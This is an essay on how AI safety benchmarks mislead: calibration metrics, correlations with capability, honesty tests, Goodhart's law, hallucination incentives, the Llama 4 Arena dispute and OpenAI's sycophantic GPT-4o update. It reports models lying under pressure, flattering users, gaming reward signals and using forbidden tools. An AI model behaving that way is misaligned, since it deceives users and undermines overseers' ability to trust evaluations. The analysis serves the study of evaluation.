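Calibration is the clearest case, because the result can be explained with algebra. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. This matters for safety because people need to know when to double-check an answer.

One popular measure is the Brier score. In its simplest form, it is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the model's confidence in its answer and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If *p* is the share of answers at a given level of confidence that turn out to be right, the score splits into two parts:

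Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part is calibration error. The second, called refinement, shrinks towards zero as the model gets more answers right, no matter how poorly calibrated its confidence is.

Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another model is right 95% of the time and always says it is 85% sure. Its confidence is off by ten points, but its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0575. Anyone who used the Brier score to compare the models' calibration would pick the wrong one.

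Ren and colleagues prefer root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the first part alone. It is 0 for the first model and 0.10 for the second, so it ranks them correctly. Across chat models on MMLU, better Brier scores had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while lower calibration error had a correlation of only 0.201. The correlations for image classifiers were similar, at 0.985 and 0.152.

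The separation is less clear on other tests. In the paper's appendix, low calibration error has a correlation of 0.479 with accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, which is above the paper's limit for a low correlation. The Brier score is also useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy usually changes little.

### What a high correlation shows

Ren and colleagues write that a safety benchmark whose scores correlate highly with general capability "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". The correlation alone can't establish that, because distinct attributes can be correlated, as height and foot size are.

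TruthfulQA scores might track capability because the benchmark tests knowledge and misses honesty, or because truthfulness improves as models get better. The 0.812 correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability is consistent with both explanations. If the first is right, researchers need a new test, but if the second is right, they can leave the problem to the people building bigger models, as Ren and colleagues recommend for such properties. Ren and colleagues acknowledge in *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a post explaining their paper, that a high correlation may mean a benchmark fails to capture the property it was made to measure.

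A property that improves with capability can matter a great deal for safety. If a chatbot tells a parent the wrong dose of a painkiller, the child is in danger whether the chatbot was lying or just didn't know. A hospital should prefer a chatbot that gets its facts right. But the hospital can't conclude from a high TruthfulQA score that the developer took special care over safety, or that the chatbot will resist manipulation.

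Ren and colleagues use correlations with capability to identify scores that a company can inflate by scaling up its models. These correlations don't test whether a score measures what its name suggests. WMDP is more closely tied to capability than anything else in the table, yet the researchers consider it safe from safetywashing because bigger models score worse.

Capability does not fully determine a model's safety score, even when the two are highly correlated. Squaring 0.812 gives 0.66, so about a third of the variation in the models' TruthfulQA ranks is not explained by their capability ranks. In the invented table, model C scores higher than model D on truthfulness despite being less capable. A developer who wants credit for safety work could compare its model's safety score with those of similarly capable models and report the difference.

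The developers with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, which would make capability and safety rise together without one causing the other. But in Ren and colleagues' results for 27 base models, which have had no chat or safety training, capability still correlated at 0.697 with TruthfulQA and at 0.703 with ETHICS, so safety training can't be the main explanation for those two. Safety training seems to matter more on other benchmarks. On BBQ's ambiguous items, the correlation is 0.308 for base models and −0.373 for chat models. For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), it is −0.792 for base models and −0.314 for chat models.

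The sample is also small. With 26 models, a correlation of −0.373 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.66 to just above zero, so the BBQ result might reflect no relationship. The correlations above 0.75 have intervals well above zero. However, eight of the 26 models belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen1.5, and they range from 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Including models of such different sizes tends to push correlations up. Among the few leading models that a buyer would consider, capability may predict safety scores much less well. The main analysis also excluded closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude, partly because the researchers couldn't get the probabilities they needed from them.

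Ren and colleagues concede that a low correlation with general capability is not evidence that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero. MACHIAVELLI has a related weakness, since its scores barely differed between models.

### The dispute over alignment theory

Ren and colleagues also draw a much more contentious conclusion, that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research". They use the term to mean arguing from general principles about which research will make AI safer, without measuring anything. For most of the areas they study, they list plausible arguments for and against working on the area, then point out that these arguments don't predict how safety scores correlate with capability. For example, one could argue that more intelligent models should be better at resisting any kind of attack.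 Yet capability correlated at 0.815 with scores on ANLI, a set of language puzzles designed to fool earlier models, and negatively with resistance to jailbreaks.

Alignment theorists can reasonably reply that much of their work is about systems that don't exist yet, such as one that becomes very competent at pursuing the wrong goal. Correlations among the chatbots of 2024 can hardly refute predictions about those systems. The benchmarks may also be poor tests of the theory. MT-Bench measures whether a model gives answers people like, and a theorist who worries about deception would expect a deceptive model to do well on it. GPQA is on the list because its creators wanted hard questions for experiments in which people supervise an AI that knows more than they do. The important result in those experiments is how much the people improve, so it is unsurprising that the model's own score measures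 capability.

The arguments that Ren and colleagues label "dubious" include one that separates truthfulness (saying what is true) from honesty (saying what one believes). Several of the same researchers built a successful benchmark on that distinction a year later. *The bitter lesson for AI safety research* softens the criticism by exempting broader speculation about risks and crediting early theorists with the idea of corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it. Its remaining advice is to measure before making claims about how current models behave, which few theorists would oppose.

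### Results on newer models

The post also warns that the correlations may change as models improve. This had already happened with TruthfulQA. Bigger models at first did worse on it because they repeated more human misconceptions, but later they did better. The researchers expected the same to happen with sycophancy.

The evidence since then is mixed. *BrokenMath* (2025) asked ten models to prove false theorems and found that models that were better at math were less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.62. Even the best, GPT-5, produced a "proof" 29% of the time. *Check My Work?* (2025) tested how far a student's wrong answer could sway OpenAI's models. The small versions were easier to sway than the full ones, but GPT-4.1 was easier to sway than the older and less capable GPT-4o.

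In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave in to misleading hints on 8 of 100 hard mathematics problems and GPT-3.5 on none. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 gave in 24% to 32% of the time. The researchers think GPT-3.5 was too weak to make up reasoning that led to the wrong answer on the hard ones. None of these studies repeats Ren and colleagues' sycophancy test, so the correlation they found may still hold, but sycophancy doesn't always get worse with capability.

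*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It compares capability, measured with MMLU and GPQA, with two kinds of safe behaviour. The first was refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, more capable models did worse at this (a correlation of −0.44), but the correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40. The second was refusing harmful requests in spite of jailbreaks, where the correlation rose from 0.08 with 21 models to 0.34 with 41. Both changes could be due to chance, and neither behaviour seems to be just a reflection of capability.

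The developer seems to matter a lot for both. When Wang and colleagues compared only models from the same company, the correlations with capability averaged −0.14 and 0.26, and companies with similarly capable models got quite different safety scores. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports a similar pattern on StrongReject, a test with 31 jailbreak methods, where only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80.

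Wang and colleagues found that the result also depends on the metric for R-Judge, as it does for calibration. In this benchmark, a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether each was safe. Models' accuracy on safe and unsafe records, with both kinds weighted equally, correlated at 0.71 with their MMLU scores. Their accuracy on safe records alone correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested just nine models, which is a good reason to distrust correlations from so few models.

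In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced separate public rankings for capability and risk. The risk ranking includes MACHIAVELLI and a measure of overconfidence. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on capability but ninth on risk, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked safest and averaged second place on capability. Two models are too few to show a trend, but a single combined ranking would have hidden the difference between them.

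### Separating honesty from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to be a safety test that a model can't pass through knowledge alone. It defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to get someone else to believe it, so a model that sincerely repeats a myth is inaccurate but honest.

MASK has 1,500 examples. In each, a prompt pushes the model to say something false, perhaps by casting it as a press officer with an embarrassing statistic to hide. Separately, the testers ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no questions, they also ask two indirect ones. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Another language model identifies the answer in each reply, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. The benchmark measures accuracy separately,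 by comparing the belief with the truth.

Among the ten models whose lie rates the MASK paper lists, the rates ranged from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for xAI's Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.873) but less honest (−0.599). On this evidence, a company could not have raised its MASK score just by training a bigger model.

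The negative figure may make bigger models look worse than they are. If a model gives inconsistent neutral answers, MASK records that it has no belief and doesn't count a lie. Small models are inconsistent more often. Suppose a small model has a clear belief in half the examples and lies in half of those, while a large one has a clear belief in 90% and lies in 40% of those. The small model's lie rate is 25% and the large one's is 36%, even though the large one lies less often when it has a clear belief. Capability can therefore affect the headline score, although MASK was designed to prevent this.

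Not every failure on MASK is clearly a lie. Some examples ask the model to write disinformation for other people to read, and a model that complies may be following a writing instruction rather than lying. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues did check their labels against human ones on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement. When they asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied, its answers matched the labels 83.6% of the time. The test leaves out deception by omission and doesn't penalise evasive answers.

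*PropensityBench* (2025) tries to separate what models choose to do from what they can do. It gives a model a task and two tools that would both complete it, one safe and one that the instructions forbid. The safe tool always returns an error, and a series of messages puts the model under growing pressure to finish. On average, models used the forbidden tool in 46.9% of scenarios by the time the pressure peaked. Without pressure, OpenAI's o3 used it in about 2% of scenarios. The researchers found that this tendency was only weakly related to general capability.

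Even this test does not fully separate safety from capability. The safe tool requires the model to look up several pieces of information first, while the forbidden one needs no input. A weak model might use the forbidden tool because it never worked out how to operate the safe one. The researchers therefore report a separate score for how well each model can use the tools.

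## Harm from optimising for a flawed score

A benchmark that measures a mix of safety and something else does little damage if people only read the results. It does more damage when a company uses the score to choose which model to release or to reward a model during training, because both uses favour anything that raises the score, including behaviour the benchmark scores highly by mistake.

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that turning a measure into a target ruins it as a measure, is too strong, because some measures stay useful under a lot of pressure. Others become worse than useless, and the difference depends largely on the kind of errors they contain.

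### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which selecting for a measure can fail to serve the goal behind it. In the regressional form, choosing the highest score means selecting partly for error in the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person in a city is probably not its best player.

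In the extremal form, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. Likewise, a higher refusal rate is probably a good sign in ordinary chatbots, but not in one that refuses everything.

The causal form arises when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as a teacher does by changing pupils' grades. Similarly, if a judge wrongly counts apologies as refusals, a developer can raise her chatbot's refusal score by training it to apologise before it helps.

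The adversarial form involves another party with different aims. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people started breeding them. Similarly, if a regulator allowed only chatbots that refused 90% of a public list of requests, a company could pass by training its chatbot on that list. The model itself could be the other party if it can tell a test from real use.

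### Picking the best of a hundred

The regressional form is simple to calculate. Suppose a company has 100 versions of a chatbot and wants to release the best one. Each version has a true quality *G*, and its test score *M* is *G* plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The largest of 100 draws from this distribution averages about 2.51. That is the quality the company would get if it could see quality directly. It sees only *M*, which has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and so a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of the 100 scores therefore averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55. Since quality and error contribute equally to the variance, each accounts on average for half of any given score:

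average *G* at score *M* = *M* × Var(*G*) / Var(*M*) = *M* / 2

| | Average |
|---|---|
| Quality of a version picked at random | 0 |
| Quality of the version with the highest score | 1.77 |
| Quality of the truly best version | 2.51 |
| Score of the version with the highest score | 3.55 |

The winner's score is twice its true quality, so anyone who takes the score at face value will overrate the chatbot. Choosing by score still achieved 71% of the improvement that choosing by true quality would have brought. *Embedded Agency* says the regressional form seems the easiest to beat, since anyone who knows the size of the errors can use Bayes' theorem to correct for them. Here the correction halves every score, which gives a realistic estimate of the winner's quality but doesn't find a better winner, because the versions stay in the same order.

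Testing the winner again may not reveal the problem either. Suppose chance causes only a fifth of the error variance and the rest comes from lasting quirks of the test, such as the judge's tendency to overrate apologies. A second test would remove the winner's good luck and lower its score from 3.55 to about 3.19 on average, still well above its actual quality of 1.77.

All this assumes that large errors are extremely rare, as they are under the normal distribution. Suppose instead that one version in a hundred exploits a bug in the test that adds 10 points to its score, and that such versions are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. A version that exploits the bug will almost always win. The chance that at least one version exploits it is about 10% if the company tests ten versions and about 63% if it tests a hundred. The winner's true quality averages about 0.99 with ten versions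 and about 0.77 with a hundred, so testing more versions leaves the company with a worse one on average.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves more generally that Goodhart's law is very weak if the errors are normally distributed. It becomes strong if the errors follow a power law, in which enormous values are uncommon but far from impossible, and have a thicker tail than the goal. In that case, among the top scores, a higher score goes with lower quality.

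### Choosing a model and training one

In these examples, the versions exist before anyone looks at their scores, so choosing among them can promote a bad version but can't create a fault that none of them had. Training can create a new fault because it uses the score to change the model.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) briefly describes the usual method, reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's system gives each one a rating, called the reward, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Because this process repeats many times, a trick that at first appears in only one of a thousand responses can become common.

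The ratings often come from a reward model, which has learned to predict what people will like. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains how one could go wrong. Suppose informative answers tend to be long. A reward model may learn to favour length itself, and a chatbot trained with it will then write longer answers that are no better. This is an instance of the causal form. The researchers didn't expect to see the adversarial form, because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately. They warned that their results might not hold for more capable models.

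Repeated selection can have similar effects. If a company makes each new batch of versions by modifying the last winner, a fault can grow from batch to batch. A test that played no part in training can still catch a fault that the reward encouraged, but a company loses much of that protection if it uses the same measure to train a model and to approve it.

### Accuracy scores that reward guessing

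Language models often state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they argue that ordinary benchmarks help hallucination persist.

Benchmarks don't cause all such errors. If a person's birthday appears only once in a base model's training text, the model has little basis for telling the right date from a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, one should expect the base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give developers no reason to reward that answer.

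Suppose a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right. Under plain accuracy scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever *p* is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues would deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how sure it should be before it answers. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, a guess is worth

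*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*

on average. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the guess has to be worth exactly zero when *p* equals *t*. That gives *t* = (1 − *t*)*k*, and therefore

*k* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) Under plain accuracy, a model that is 30% confident gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. With the penalty, the same guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, an average loss of 1.8 points.

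Penalising wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Two models might answer the same 60 questions out of 100 correctly. On the other 40, one answers "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 12 right and 28 wrong. The model that guesses scores higher on accuracy, 72 to 60. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, its score falls to −12, while the other model still scores 60.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer with a made-up fact. The researchers therefore doubt that new hallucination tests will help much, because a company that improves its result on one may lose points on the nine benchmarks that customers look at.

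The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same complaint about incentives and launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge whose net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise refusals. This is a penalty of 1 point in the formula above, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident.

The test also has a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully correct. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted it didn't know. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

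The rate doesn't measure how often a model is wrong overall. If a model answers 65% of the questions correctly, a rate of 59% means that about 21% of all its responses are wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on this test, after Claude Fable 5.2.

In earlier results from the same test, the top model depended on the scoring rule. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54 against Fable 5.1's 46. Subtracting Fable 5.1's net score from its accuracy implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. A student preparing for a quiz might choose Fable 5.1, but a nurse who can look up what the chatbot doesn't know should probably prefer Carbon.

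Wrong guesses do more harm when users can't recognise them. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge such as "probably". Models hedged more when they were wrong, but hedging was a weak signal of error, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. When a question left out something essential, models usually either asked for clarification or answered as if nothing were missing. Only 27 of the 471 answers to such questions mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. Plain accuracy scoring gives no credit for mentioning gaps or stating assumptions either.

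It is harder to say how much of this benchmarks cause. Kalai and colleagues prove what a model should do to get the best score, but their proof doesn't show how much of the guessing in real models comes from developers chasing scores. The developers of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra faced the same leaderboards, yet one model had a rate of 4% and the other 59%. Developers evidently have a good deal of room to resist the incentive.

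*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations for hallucination. The first is a mathematical proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Even if the proof is right, it doesn't explain why a model guesses about ordinary facts instead of declining to answer. The second is that models are trained on human ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The paper also cites evidence that larger models can judge reasonably well when they are likely to be right, which suggests that developers could get them to admit uncertainty more often.

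Penalties for wrong answers may not suit every benchmark. Kalai and colleagues would add them to SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, but Artificial Analysis points out that an attempt at writing new code can be useful even if it might fail. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while someone who asks a model for a date can't check the answer as quickly.

Accuracy and restraint can also improve together. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on an earlier version of the test, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher.

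Mainstream rankings have started to change as well. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to not hallucinating. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest. If the 5% applies to 100 minus the hallucination rate, one more right answer would add 0.1 points to the model's index score and one wrong answer would subtract 0.125. Guessing would then raise its expected score only when it is more than about 56% confident. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but it applies to only one test out of nine, and the questions may not mention the penalty.

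### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard created in 2023, has no answer key. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. If models A and B have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the chance that A beats B is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

so a model with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of the time.

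In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which appeared to rank second in the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The blogger Simon Willison reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* and then corrected himself. Meta's announcement had attributed the rating of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", not the model it released.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also published more than 2,000 of the model's matches. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena then added the version that Meta had released, and Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind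 in benchmark rankings* quotes a post by a user who found it in 32nd place.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. Voters also did prefer its answers. But people who chose Maverick because of its ranking got a model that behaved differently from the ranked one, and they couldn't tell from the Arena's score how much of the preference came from better content and how much from emoticons.

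Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) accused the Arena of favouring large companies more generally. Its audit of 2 million matches and 243 models found that some companies could test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the result they liked, which is the best-of-a-hundred problem on a smaller scale. The audit identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested shortly before Llama 4 came out.

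The two sides disagree about how much this helps. Simulations by Singh and colleagues gave two estimates that are hard to reconcile, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and a gain of about 50 from testing 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. The arithmetic supports this objection. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 averages 1.87, so the two estimates correspond to standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points.

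In LMArena's own simulation, 50 tests with 3,000 votes produced a gain of about 11 points, which would raise the chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to less than 52%. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in LMArena's defence, distinguishes between picking a version that scored well by luck and picking a better one. Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, and a benchmark is meant to help a company find its best version.

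Singh and colleagues also tried the method in practice. They entered the same model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, and the difference is only about one standard error, which supports this. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. That difference is about two standard errors, so at least some of it is probably real.

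LMArena seems to be right that luck has a small effect on ratings based on thousands of votes. But it treats a version that wins more votes as better, and the customised Llama 4 suggests that this isn't always so. If voters like emoticons, new votes from similar people will show the same preference. Willison found LMArena's first reply disappointing. LMArena had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, but Willison pointed out that companies could still test dozens of models and choose the one with the highest score.

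Companies can also train on the Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of this data, while 83 models with publicly downloadable weights received less than a third combined. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the added data did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

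LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the experiment provides no evidence about how people would vote. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because training on data like the test's own could change that relationship. The experiment shows that models can learn the style of a preference test without becoming much better at anything else, but it doesn't measure how much their Arena rankings would rise.

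Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they acknowledge that this experience prompted the study. They want LMArena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once. LMArena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any company may enter private versions if there is capacity. It promised that if a company tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes after release. New votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but they don't affect a company's incentive to train for the voters' tastes.

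### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI reported in its first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

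OpenAI later explained in a post-mortem that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

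A small change in how much each reward counts can be enough to make training encourage flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward deducts 1 point for a flattering answer and the thumbs reward adds 2. If the main reward has a weight of 80% and the thumbs reward 20%, flattery lowers the model's total reward by 0.4 points. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, flattery raises the total by 0.2 points.

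Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results mostly looked good. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time and its published rules for the model discouraged it.

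OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease, mainly because users had responded well to it, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback the company had just added as a reward. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, it would probably do well on a test of approval. A separate sycophancy test could have revealed the problem even while users were happy.

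By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see problems in the model's behaviour. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce them, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The post-mortem is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it offers the causes only as an "early assessment". It doesn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so the reward may have mattered more or less than OpenAI thinks. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. In the first statement, which users discussed on OpenAI's forum under the title *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither statement estimates how many people the update harmed.

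The testers' warning is also easier to appreciate in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If they often had, a vague sense that something was off would have been a weak reason to overrule the other results.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and bad personality traits as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users and began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. The sycophancy tests will be most useful if OpenAI keeps them out of training, because a model rewarded for passing them could learn to do so while still flattering people in ways they don't cover.

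## How benchmarks can steer research toward the wrong problems

A misleading score can waste effort even if no company trains a model to raise it, because researchers also use scores to decide which problems to work on. The argument that benchmarks misdirect research has three premises:

1. Researchers and developers choose their work partly by benchmark scores.
2. Some influential scores don't track the goal of the work.
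3. Other signals, such as users' complaints and colleagues' criticism, correct the mistake too slowly.

If all three hold, some effort goes to the wrong problems. Suppose conferences mainly accept safety papers that report higher scores on a refusal benchmark, and that benchmark contains only blunt requests in English. Researchers would then have little reason to study requests in Hindi or long role-plays, even if those caused most of the harm.

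The conclusion also implies that people would have done something more useful with a better benchmark or none at all. That is much harder to establish than any of the premises.

### How scores affect what people work on

Funders have often created benchmarks to steer research. From 1993 to 1998, the US government spent more than $6.5 million on a face recognition challenge because the Defense Department wanted researchers to take up the subject. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) accept benchmarks for specific tasks like this one, but object when researchers treat a benchmark as a measure of general ability and the whole field starts pursuing it.

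ImageNet tests whether a program can name the object in a photograph, and GLUE is a set of language tasks. ImageNet's creators took its categories from WordNet, an existing database of English words. GLUE's creators collected 30 proposals from colleagues in an informal survey, then dropped some for practical reasons such as licensing. Neither team began with a theory of what seeing or understanding language involves, yet researchers came to treat high scores as progress toward those abilities. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) finds that scientists use benchmarks to justify claims the tests weren't designed to support.

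Raji and colleagues also give an example from the 1960s, when chess programs improved most by searching more deeply through possible moves. AI researchers therefore concentrated on search and neglected other problems and methods. Raji and colleagues also quote Kiri Wagstaff, who complained in 2012 that "legions" of machine learning researchers had sought the best classifier of irises or mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology. One could reply that those researchers wanted better learning algorithms, and that irises may be as useful for developing them as any other subject.

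Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how heavily researchers rely on a few datasets. They studied 26,691 machine learning papers on 133 kinds of task, using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. If a field has *n* datasets, *xᵢ* is the number of times papers use dataset *i*, and *x̄* is the average, the coefficient is

*G* = Σ|*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / [2*n*(*n* − 1)*x̄*]

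where the sum runs over every ordered pair of datasets. It is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. In a field with four datasets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each, it is 360/600, or 0.60. That was the median across fields in 2020. Allowing for each field's size and age, the researchers estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though language research showed less of an increase. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of all uses.

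Researchers often borrow datasets from other tasks, too. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation tested their programs on data made for image generation.

Koch and colleagues accept that some concentration on a few datasets is healthy, because researchers need a common test to compare results and some data are very expensive to collect. A dataset's popularity also doesn't show that it changed anyone's choice of problem. *DataFinder* (2023) reports that nearly half of the robotics papers it studied used KITTI, a set of recordings from a car. Some researchers may have chosen their problem first and then used KITTI because their colleagues knew it.

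Reviewers can determine which datasets researchers use. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) write that reviewers commonly criticise papers for leaving out a particular dataset. They checked papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and found that all of them used GLUE. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks involve comparing two or more pieces of text, which suits some model designs better than others.

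A benchmark's choice of tasks can decide which model wins. Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of about 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, and worked out which model would have come first if the benchmark had contained only four of those tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners, though nearly 50 models never won and chance may explain some of the changes at the top. Even so, a small lead can grow, because a winning method attracts follow-up work and careful tuning that improve it further, while its rivals get less attention.

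Researchers also have career and commercial reasons to follow scores. In their review of about 100 studies, Eriksson and colleagues describe a conflict between evaluating a model carefully and publishing a new one quickly, and they note that companies use benchmark results to attract customers and investors. One study in the review compared what doctors wanted from AI with the available medical benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks didn't meet those needs, and the tasks doctors most urgently wanted had no benchmark. The review can't show how common such problems are, because Eriksson and colleagues deliberately collected criticism of benchmarks.

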